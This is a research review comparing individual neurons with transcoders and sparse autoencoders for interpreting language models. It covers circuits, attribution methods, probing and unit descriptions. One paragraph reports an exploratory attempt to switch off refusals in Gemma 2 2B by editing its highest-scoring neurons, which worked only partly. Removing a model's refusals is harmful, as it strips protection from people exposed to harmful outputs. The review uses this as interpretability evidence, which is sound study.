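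After the freezing, the only nonlinear step left is the multiplication inside each gated neuron. If its two factors are 3 and 2, the product is 6. Each factor's contribution is its value times its gradient, and its gradient is the other factor, so each contributes 6. The contributions add up to 12, twice the product. RelP therefore halves the gradient at every such multiplication. Arora and colleagues prove that this keeps the total score the same as it passes back through the layers. Without the halving, the score would double at each gated MLP.

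RelP's advantage over attribution patching depends on what the researcher is scoring. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences about who gave something to whom. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's correlation with activation patching was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. On a benchmark that scores whole attention heads and MLP blocks instead of neurons, Arora and colleagues found that RelP's average error on Llama 3.1 was 0.08, no better than that of the best version of attribution patching.

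Because RelP freezes the attention weights, its scores leave out any effect a neuron has by changing which tokens a later layer attends to. The ablation tests use the original model with nothing frozen, so an inaccurate score can make a circuit larger or less faithful, but it can't make the circuit look better than it is.

### Verb agreement in about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues tested these choices on Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of sentence from Marks and colleagues' benchmark:

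| Task | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents … are | The parent … is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers … like | The athlete that the manager … likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like … does | The athletes that the managers like … do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars … have | The secretary near the cars … has |

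For each task, they used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the neurons and another 40 pairs to test them. With integrated gradients, switching from MLP outputs to hidden activations made the circuits a hundred times smaller, as mentioned earlier, but they were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, so the neuron circuits were about as small as the SAE circuits.

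If anything, the comparison favoured the SAEs. A circuit of SAE features could include an error node, which can carry everything the dictionary missed at that point, while a neuron is a single number.

Some of the neurons have a plausible role. One in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages and is important at the subject of the sentence. At the last token, just before the verb, the important neurons are mostly in the final layers.

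However, the circuits contain only MLP neurons, so the attention heads stay active throughout the test. A "200-neuron" circuit therefore also relies on all of the model's attention, which has to carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the verb's position.

A list of neurons also doesn't show how they work together. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons to get above 80% faithfulness. Nobody can read a diagram that size, and they acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

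An auditor may have no matching sentence in which the behaviour is absent. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring without the changed sentences, measuring each neuron's activity from zero. Hidden activations again gave the smallest circuits, and RelP again beat integrated gradients. The auditor would still need a number that measures the behaviour. Here it was how much the model favoured the right verb over the wrong one. Such a measure is easy to define for grammar but much harder to define for a behaviour like covering up a mistake.

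The main result also held in two other models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Hidden activations gave far smaller circuits than MLP outputs and came close to the SAEs. A wider SAE, tested in the 2B model, made little difference.

### From Dallas to Austin

Verb agreement is a simple behaviour, so Arora and colleagues also studied questions that need two steps, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They wrote 50 of these for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. To answer this one, the model presumably has to work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

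For the Dallas question, RelP found 257 neurons with high scores. The researchers picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activity by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

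They also tested one "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, on all 50 questions. Changing only this neuron's activity switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of them.

This is good evidence that the model represents the intermediate step, but the choice of the 23 neurons makes it a weaker explanation of the whole answer. The six groups match those that earlier researchers had used cross-layer transcoders to find in a different model, so Arora and colleagues knew what they were looking for. The match is also less surprising if, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found, many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. The other 234 neurons have no stated role. Arora and colleagues also left out 12 neurons that were active on every data set, which makes the circuit easier to read, but a neuron that is always active can still be necessary.

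### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a smaller group of neurons with a more precise function. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What month is six months after August?" The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than working with a circle of twelve months. It uses the same addition mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

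They found the neurons with the help of learned directions. First they trained a small set of directions in the residual stream that carry the answer. To check them, they copied the activity along these directions from one prompt into another and saw whether the second prompt's answer changed as predicted. The answer appeared just after the MLP block of layer 18. They then looked for neurons in that block whose output weights point largely along the learned directions. If $d$ holds a neuron's output weights and $Rd$ is the part of $d$ that lies along the directions, the score is

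$$\omega = \frac{\|Rd\|}{\|d\|}$$

A neuron that writes only along the learned directions scores 1. For addition, 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons scored above 0.4. These included nearly all the neurons selected for months, weekdays and hours.

When Feucht and colleagues set the 28 neurons to zero, accuracy on sums fell from 95% to 24%. When they set all the other neurons in the layer to zero, accuracy fell only to 86%. Most of the new errors came from sums of two large numbers, so the cut-off of 0.4 probably excluded some neurons that help with those sums. These tests cover one layer of one model, and the other layers worked normally.

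The neurons fall into clusters that each track the sum in a repeating cycle of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 18 + 4 = 22, the cycle-of-10 neurons indicate a last digit of 2, and the cycle-of-2 neurons indicate an even number. Each neuron in a cluster adds a vector in the same plane, and the vector's length depends on the neuron's activity. Together, these vectors point to the answer on a circle, though a single vector may not. The neurons do the computing, but their combined result makes sense only in the learned plane, so neurons and learned directions explain different things here.

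The explanation also helps locate errors. The model gives the wrong month for some questions, such as "twenty months after October". In 63% of the tests on such questions, copying the model's activity into an ordinary addition prompt produced the correct sum, which is 30 for this example. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

### Finding groups without choosing a behaviour

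All of these studies began with a behaviour the researchers had chosen. Shilov and colleagues instead first looked for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that often matter together, then asked what those neurons do.

They ran the model on ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, plus about half a million chosen to cover things like code and quiz questions. For each prompt they took the model's most likely next token, $\hat{y}$, and scored each neuron's activity $h$ at the last position by

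$$\left| h\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h} \right|$$

They kept the top five neurons in each layer. As a check, they applied this score to Feucht and colleagues' prompts. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 addition neurons and 14 of the 15 weekday neurons, so two quite different methods identified many of the same neurons.

Next, the researchers built a graph linking pairs of neurons that appeared together in the top lists much more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They used the Leiden clustering algorithm to divide the graph into groups with many internal links, running it at six settings from coarse to fine. They kept groups of up to 128 neurons, which they call communities. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons that appeared in the top lists for more than 20% of prompts.

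Finally, they tested the communities on about ten million new prompts. They measured the damage from each ablation by its KL divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities for the next token stay the same and grows as they move apart. A community explains some set of its layers on a given prompt if it passes three tests:

- **Necessity:** ablating the community in those layers gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
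- **Sufficiency:** ablating every other MLP neuron in those layers, except the always-on ones, gives a divergence of at most 0.2.
- **Layer necessity:** ablating all the MLP neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, gives a divergence of at least 0.7.

The last test guards against an empty success. If the layers contribute nothing to a prediction, almost any group of neurons would seem sufficient.

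### Six neurons for "an"

One community helps the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". It has a core of six neurons, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. The intact model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" is "essential", but without the community it is "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues tested the six neurons on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", which they sampled without checking whether the community explained them. Removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. When they kept the six plus four always-on neurons and removed the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, the median divergence was only 0.053.

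Removing all the MLP neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones did less damage (a median of 3.15) than removing the six neurons alone. Other neurons in these layers probably push towards words that don't fit after "an", and the six normally outweigh them.

The researchers then tried keeping each possible combination of the six neurons on 100 prompts that the community explained. The other neurons in the six layers stayed ablated, except the always-on ones.

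| Which of the six neurons they kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 only | 0.07 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

An auditor who removed these neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Even the layer 14 neuron, which has most of the group's effect when it is the only one left, makes almost no difference when the other five are present. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. Leverage scores have a similar problem because they split the credit between duplicate neurons.

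Redundancy can also mislead the scoring methods. Suppose three neurons each have an activity of 1, and $m$ equals their total but can't go above 1. Removing any one neuron leaves a total of 2, so $m$ stays at 1. Integrated gradients, applied to one neuron at a time, gives each a score of 0 for the same reason. Freezing the ratio of output to input, as RelP does, gives each neuron 1/3. This may partly explain why RelP finds better circuits, although Arora and colleagues don't test that. Plain gradients would also give 0 here, but in the real model they still found all six "an" neurons, probably because the levelling off is rarely so complete.

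Some communities of neurons have no back-ups. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. An auditor can't tell in advance whether a community has back-ups, so they should ablate suspected neurons together as well as separately. The completeness score does this for a whole circuit. A circuit that includes only some of the neurons supporting a behaviour can be faithful and still have a poor completeness score, because the neurons left out keep the behaviour going.

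### How much the communities explain

For the 10.3% of new prompts mentioned earlier, a community explained at least one of the 30 layers that the researchers searched. A single community explained at least four layers for 8.7% of new prompts, and at least twelve for 3.3%.

Part of that coverage would arise by chance. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues randomly swapped neurons between communities, keeping each community's size and layers the same. The shuffled communities covered about 3% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. The shuffled figure may be this high because the researchers tried many combinations of layers for each community and counted a prompt if any of them passed. A few neurons may also be so influential that almost any group containing them passes.

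The same experiment gives some evidence on whether an auditor can select neurons from their activity alone. When the researchers ranked neurons by the size of their activity, without gradients, the resulting communities covered only 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled communities did. Leverage scores are more sophisticated than this ranking, but they also don't measure how a neuron's activity affects the output.

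Most of what the communities do is routine. A language model sorted a large sample of them into classes:

| Class | Share of explained prompts | Share of communities |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases, such as "each other" | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Suppressing a particular token | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Completing a word | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Vocabulary of one topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
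| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Anything else | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Some labels may be wrong, but the pattern is clear enough. The first four classes make up about 86% of the explained prompts. Retrieval and computation, which seems closest to the reasoning an auditor would want to follow, makes up 3%.

The method could be missing many communities. It uses only the last token of each prompt, so it can't find a group of neurons that reads a number at one position and uses it at another. At each setting, the clustering puts a neuron in only one community, although a neuron may take part in several computations. Common behaviours are also easier to find than rare ones. Shilov and colleagues note that failing to find a community doesn't show that none exists, so 10.3% is not an upper limit.

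*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory forum post about Gemma 2 2B, looks at a behaviour that matters more for safety, the refusal of harmful requests. It describes an attempt to switch off refusals by changing the 100 to 200 highest-scoring neurons. In some cases this made the base model start to answer. In the version trained to follow instructions, it raised the logit for answering by 5 to 7, which wasn't enough to overcome the refusal. Only replacing the residual stream in every layer and at every position of the prompt worked. This is weak evidence, from about 20 hours of work on a handful of prompts, but it suggests that some safety training is spread too widely for a short list of neurons to explain.

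## Neurons against transcoders across a whole layer

The circuits for verb agreement and addition each explain one behaviour. An auditor who doesn't know in advance what to look for needs units that describe everything a layer does, and researchers train transcoders to provide them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with transcoders, and compared this with keeping only the model's more active neurons. With the same number of active units, the neurons rebuilt the layers' outputs less accurately than either ordinary or cross-layer transcoders, and the model that ran on them matched the original's top next-token prediction less often. But even the largest transcoder, with ten million features, matched that prediction on only about half of the test prompts.

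Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the comparison on Gemma 3 4B and at first got the same result, but the result changed after they trained the neurons a little.

### Setting up the comparison

A transcoder uses a few dozen features on each token, while almost every gated neuron has at least a little activity, so a researcher has to silence most of the neurons to compare the two. Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron with activity below a fixed cut-off to zero. For gated neurons, this would also discard strong negative activity. A single cut-off also suits some layers better than others, because in some models, such as Qwen 3, typical activity grows about tenfold from the early layers to the late ones.

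Shabalin and Piotrowski use a different procedure:

1. Split each gated neuron into a positive and a negative unit, as before.
2. On each token, keep the $k$ most active units in the layer and set the rest to zero. They use 32, 64 or 128, and recommend about 64 as a baseline.
3. Pass the result through the layer's own output weights.
4. Compare it with a transcoder that has about the same number of active features per token.

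The pruned layer is then a narrow transcoder that uses the model's own weights. In Gemma 3 4B, it has 20,480 units, while the model's public transcoders have about 262,000 per layer.

There are two things to measure. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) shows how badly the units rebuild the layer's output. If $y_t$ is the true output on token $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ is the rebuilt one and $\bar{y}$ is the average output, then

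$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \|y_t - \hat{y}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|y_t - \bar{y}\|^2}$$

A perfect copy scores 0, and always guessing the average scores 1. The other measure is the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities $p$ and the probabilities $q$ after the replacement:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_w p(w) \ln \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

FVU and KL can disagree. Suppose a layer's output has two coordinates. The first is 3 or −3 and has no effect on the next word. The second is 1 or −1 and determines whether "yes" has a probability of 90% or 10%. Units that rebuild only the first coordinate have an FVU of 0.1, but the model then always gives "yes" a probability of 50%, for a KL of about 0.37. Units that rebuild only the second have a much worse FVU of 0.9 but a KL of 0.

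When the researcher replaces every layer at once, the result also depends on the input each replacement gets. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three set-ups: replacing every layer and giving each replacement the original model's activity, replacing every layer and giving each replacement activity that already contains the errors of earlier ones, and replacing one layer at a time. A replacement that copied each MLP's computation exactly would do about equally well in all three.

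### What the correction changed

Without any training, the pruned neurons of Gemma 3 4B had a high KL and an FVU above 1, so they rebuilt the output worse than a constant guess would. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that a rescaling step after each MLP block in Gemma 3 is responsible. They then added a linear correction to the pruned output $y$:

$$\hat{y} = Wy + b$$

$W$ starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and is trained for 10,000 steps to reduce both FVU and KL. In Gemma 3 4B, $W$ has about 6.6 million weights per layer, compared with about 1.3 billion in a transcoder with 262,000 features.

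With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL than the transcoders, both in this model and in others from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The neurons' FVU was still substantially higher. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without mattering to the model's predictions. Among their own transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the design in which features can fire only when their assigned neuron is highly active also reconstructed the output less well than an ordinary transcoder but had a slightly lower KL (1.15 against 1.29).

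However, the correction weakens the case for neurons. If a neuron's output weights are $d$, the corrected layer uses $Wd$ instead. The neuron's input weights and activity are still the model's own, but its output direction is now learned, and an auditor would have to archive $W$ along with the neuron's number. The correction can also make up for some of the missing neurons, as the repaired weights did in Chee and colleagues' pruned networks, so a low KL doesn't show that the original model relied mainly on the neurons that were kept.

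The comparison was also unequal, because only the neurons got this extra training on the model's predictions. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) took SAEs trained only to match activations and added KL to the loss for the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20–50% of the extra prediction loss that the SAEs had caused. A small linear correction after the SAE, much like the one above, achieved about 60% of the same gain. Transcoders would probably benefit too, and it isn't clear that the neurons would still do better. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* addresses this problem in its own comparison by retraining every transcoder on KL, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's result needs a similar control.

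They also tried adding a skip connection, a learned linear map from the layer's input directly to its output. This improved the neurons' FVU but not their KL. The paper's main text says that this and a further term close some of the gap with transcoders, but its appendix puts the transcoders' FVU between the neurons' scores with and without the skip connection, which would mean the gap closed completely. Either way, the improvement is not evidence that neurons explain the layer, because the skip connection carries part of the output without going through any neuron.

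### Transcoder features that copy neurons

When Shabalin and Piotrowski built circuits from transcoder features and from neurons for the same model, they noticed that the two circuits often contained nearly the same units. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder direction matches a neuron's input direction and its decoder direction matches the same neuron's output weights, each with a cosine similarity above a cut-off of 0.6 or 0.7. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so such matches are very unlikely to be chance.

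They looked for neuron features in 13 public transcoders. The table shows some of the results at the stricter cut-off, averaged separately over the first and second halves of each model's layers. The Gemma 3 rows are for the sparser of two available versions.

| Model | Share of dictionary, late layers | Share of active features, early layers | Share of active features, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
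| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 9.4% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.7% | 43% | 35% |

Neuron features made up more than half of the active features in the late layers of seven of the 13 transcoders. The share in early layers ranged from 10% to 46%, and in two of the 13 it was higher in early layers than in late ones. The shares are larger under the looser cut-off, with 83% of active features counting as neuron features two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B.

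Neuron features fire over ten times as often as other features, so they make up a much larger share of the activity than of the dictionary. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature fires about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same contexts, so it is not an exact copy and could be easier to interpret. Wider dictionaries copy more of the layer, up to a point. In that layer, 78% of the neurons had a feature with a matching decoder when the dictionary had 32,000 features, and 93% did with 256,000. Increasing the dictionary to a million features did not raise the share further.

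The 28 addition neurons from layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B are a useful test because Feucht and colleagues had already shown what they do. In a public transcoder for this layer, 87 features write to the same learned directions as those neurons. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%, nearly as much as removing the neurons did. Of these, 63 have decoders that closely match a neuron's, and removing only those lowered accuracy to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of training. But the 24 may well be back-ups, like the redundant neurons that Shilov and colleagues found for "an", because removing them together with the 63 lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone.

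### Responding to small changes

A transcoder can reproduce a layer's output correctly and still respond wrongly when the input changes. Suppose a layer copies two input numbers to its output, and a transcoder has one active feature whose encoder and decoder both point along (0.71, 0.71). For the input (0.71, 0.71), the feature reproduces the output exactly. If the input shifts by (0.1, −0.1), the layer's output shifts by the same amount, but the feature's output doesn't change.

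The Jacobian of a layer is a table of these responses. Each entry gives the rate at which one output coordinate changes with one input coordinate. The Jacobian of a transcoder is a sum over its active features, where $u_i$ is a feature's encoder direction and $d_i$ its decoder direction:

$$J_{\text{transcoder}} = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} d_i u_i^\top$$

Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between this table and the layer's Jacobian, with each treated as one long list of numbers. In the example, the layer's Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the feature's has two rows of (0.5, 0.5), so the alignment is 0.71.

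In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found an alignment of about 0.3 for the whole transcoder. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, and the remaining features scored about 0.05. All six Gemma 3 transcoders they tested showed the same pattern in their late layers, except the last few. An equal number of the model's own neurons, with no correction, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders.

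Neurons have an advantage on this test because the layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each neuron. The pruned neurons therefore reproduce some of the terms exactly, and a close copy of a neuron gets most of the same credit. But learned features could in principle have beaten the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski used an SVD of the Jacobian to calculate the highest alignment that any equally large set of features could reach on each token. The neurons came fairly close to that limit, while the transcoders fell well short. This is good evidence that most non-neuron features don't describe how the layer responds to small changes. They could still describe how it responds to larger changes, which the researchers didn't test. The non-neuron features are also less likely to reappear when training starts from a different random seed.

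### Where learned features do better

Transcoders have an advantage when someone wants a circuit small enough to read. Ameisen and colleagues define the replacement score as the share of influence that avoids error nodes. When neurons are pruned, the error nodes carry whatever the silenced neurons contributed. Keeping every neuron gives a perfect score of 1, but the circuit is then too large to read. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested neurons and transcoders on 30 prompts, including at a more practical 10 to 100 active units per token. In that range, the public Gemma 3 transcoders scored higher than neurons, but Shabalin and Piotrowski's own TopK transcoders did not.

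The clearest advantage is in recognising two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "public health". Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 1,500 phrases whose words occur together far more often than they would by chance. For each phrase, they collected 1,600 passages that contain it, 800 that contain only the first word and 800 that contain only the second. They then searched the first six layers for the single unit that best separated passages with the phrase from those without it. Finally, they found the passage that activated this unit most strongly in a large sample of web text, and checked whether it contained the phrase.

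| Units | Strongest passage contains the phrase |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B transcoder | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B transcoder, ordinary TopK | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B transcoder, Matryoshka | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B neurons | 20.1% |

This test is strict because a neuron that responds to the phrase and to something else will often fail it. That strictness seems right for an auditor, who wants to know whether a unit's activity reliably indicates one thing. The two Qwen transcoders separated the phrases about equally well, but the one trained with nested dictionaries passed eight times as often, so the result depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained.

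Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers contains 128 small blocks, called experts, and uses only eight of them on any token. The experts in each layer have about 90,000 neurons in total, enough for some neurons to specialise in phrases. Many of the largest open models have this design, so neurons may be more useful in those models than results from smaller models suggest.

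A transcoder can also combine neurons with mixed meanings into a feature that is easier to interpret. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and a third to words that sound like "red", such as "ted". One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders has a feature whose strongest examples are all the word "red". The feature's decoder is roughly a weighted sum of four neurons' output weights. It isn't clear whether the model uses this combination as a unit.

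### What a probe can show

To test more kinds of concepts than phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski used 113 yes-or-no tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The tasks include judging whether a named athlete plays basketball, whether a headline ran on the front page, and whether an AI wrote a text.

The method is sparse probing. The researcher records every unit's activity on the last token of each text, picks the $k$ units whose average activity differs most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trains a simple classifier on those units. The score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing scores 0.5.

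With one unit per task, neurons had a higher average AUC than transcoders in all eight models tested. The lead ranged from 0.011 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.071 in Gemma 2 2B. In a second set of results in the same paper, both scored higher, and neurons still did better. There, Gemma 3 4B's neurons did better on 70 tasks and its transcoder on 18, with 25 ties. The researchers chose the best layer for each task using the test data, which inflates the scores for both.

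A high score shows that a unit's activity separates the two groups of texts in one data set, but not that the unit represents the concept being tested. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature with an AUC of 0.82 for telling AI-written text from human text, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that data set, the AI-written texts were more likely to end with a full stop, while the human ones more often ended with a space. If 90% of the AI texts and 26% of the human ones had ended with a full stop, for example, a unit that detected only that difference would score 0.82. Another feature scored 0.782 at recognising headlines from Barack Obama's presidency, although it responded to strings of numbers.

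Polysemantic units can also score well on probes. A neuron that responds to both cities and numbers will get a perfect score for detecting cities if the "no" examples contain no numbers. In the phrase experiment, the best single neurons in each of Gemma 3 4B's first six layers had average AUCs of 0.85 to 0.89, and groups of eight reached 0.98 or more, but none of the single neurons chosen had its target phrase in the passage that activated it most. Probing therefore can't establish that neurons represent these 113 concepts better than transcoders do.

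Researchers also score learned features in other ways, but several are less reliable than probing. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combined eight measures into a standard test and found that improvements in reconstruction and sparsity often did not improve results on more practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) then checked six of the measures by repeating them with new random seeds, following their scores as SAEs trained, and, where possible, testing them on artificial data with known features.

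Two of the six tests failed badly. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features most relevant to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned an unwanted clue, such as gender, and checks whether removing a few features stops the classifier from using it. When the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

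Probing on the 113 tasks was the most reliable measure. Chanin estimated that, with one feature per task, an accuracy difference of 0.004 between two SAEs would exceed the noise from random seeds. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured AUC rather than accuracy, but their gaps of 0.011 to 0.071 are probably too large to be seed noise. Chanin also found that even this test did not reliably distinguish SAEs that differed in only one training setting, so it is better suited to comparing neurons with transcoders than to choosing between two similar transcoders.

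## Describing what a unit responds to

A probe score shows that a unit's activity separates two sets of texts, but an auditor also has to say in words what the unit responds to. Researchers usually do this in four steps, which are the same for neurons and learned features:

1. Run a large collection of text or images through the network and collect the inputs on which the unit is most active. These are its top-activating examples.
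2. Ask a person or a language model to describe what the examples have in common.
3. Test whether the description predicts the unit's activity on new inputs.
4. Change the unit's activity and check whether the network's output changes as the description implies.

Language models now write most descriptions and do much of the testing, so descriptions take little human effort. Neuronpedia is a public website for browsing units. In November 2026, its blog, *The Residual Stream* (2026), announced a release with 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations.

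### Testing a description

Step 3 takes several forms. In a detection test, a judge reads the description and a passage and predicts whether the unit will fire. In a simulation test, the judge predicts how strongly it will fire, and the score is usually the correlation between the predicted and real activity. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a simulation test that Steven Bills and colleagues ran in 2023. They gave GPT-4 the five text excerpts that activated a neuron most strongly, had it write a description, and then had it use that description to predict the neuron's activity on five to ten new excerpts. Oikarinen and Weng recommend using different models to write the description and predict the activity, because a single model could misunderstand a concept in the same way both times and still get a good score.

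Detection is the easier test, but its scores can be misleading. Suppose a unit fires on one passage in 1,000, and a judge using the description is right 95% of the time, both when the unit fires and when it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 real cases but also raise 4,995 false alarms. A description can therefore score 95% and still be poor at picking out the right passages from a realistic log.

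In a third kind of test, a language model writes some texts that fit the description and some that don't, and the researcher checks whether the unit is more active on the first set. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and interventions gave little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role described.

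Some of these errors come from asking for one description per neuron. *NeuronScope* (2026) points out that this produces vague generalisations when a neuron responds to several distinct patterns, and that most methods generate the description once without checking it against the neuron's activity. Its method repeatedly revises the description, using the neuron's activity as feedback.

### Skiing at the top, dogs lower down

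Looking only at the strongest examples can also miss whole topics. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. (A "neuron" here is a channel, a detector that the network applies across the whole image, and its response is the average over the image.) Someone who looked only at the top 15 images would label the neuron "skiing" and miss the dog-like animals.

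Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero and measured the change in accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 test images. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activity and added up the sizes of the changes, starting with the images where the neuron was most active.

| Strongest images included | Share of the neuron's effect, all layers | Share of the effect, last group of layers |
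|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 5,000 | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 25,000 | 77.5% | 84.6% |

A top-15 image matters nearly nine times as much as an average image, but 15 images account for almost none of the total. The table probably overstates the importance of weak activity. It adds up absolute changes, so thousands of tiny effects count towards the total even though they would cancel out in the overall loss.

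Oikarinen and Weng's remedy is to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. If $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c$ appears in image $x$, the predicted activity is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x)$$

One description of neuron 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. The method fits these weights to the neuron's whole range of activity, so the description can also include topics the neuron responds to more weakly. When the researchers replaced real activity with simulated activity, these descriptions scored more than three times as high as earlier ones.

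### Tests with people

In two studies, people compared neurons with combinations of neurons, and the combinations did better in both. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, ran three online experiments on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, with 481 participants in total. They counted a unit as interpretable if people could recognise a common visual pattern in the images that activated it most and find the same pattern in new images. Directions from a learned dictionary were consistently more interpretable than neurons, and the difference was larger in deeper layers.

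*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares the neurons of AlexNet, an older classifier, with its principal components. These components are the right singular vectors of the centred activation matrix, so finding them doesn't require a sparse dictionary. The most important components captured more of the network's activity than the most important neurons, strongly affected its output, and were significantly easier for participants to interpret. This result fits poorly with the analogy to genes, in which singular vectors were the uninterpretable option.

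Colin and colleagues' result counts especially against neurons because it concerns their strongest activations, which should be the easiest to interpret. It doesn't show that the network used the dictionary directions, since recognising a pattern in some images tests only readability. Both studies also used image networks from 2012 to 2015, so the results may not apply to current language models.

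### Sorting tests and experts

The comparison gives a different result in language models. Shabalin and Piotrowski used a sorting test, in which a judge has to tell which unit an example belongs to. A unit that responds to one thing should be easy to tell apart from others. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neurons did as well as transcoder features at their strongest activations but worse across the whole activation range. The neurons' weaker activations formed several groups, each of which made sense on its own.

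Shabalin and Piotrowski relied on automated measures and did not run a systematic study with people. This makes it hard to tell whether neurons do better here than in the image studies because language models are different or because the evaluation method is different.

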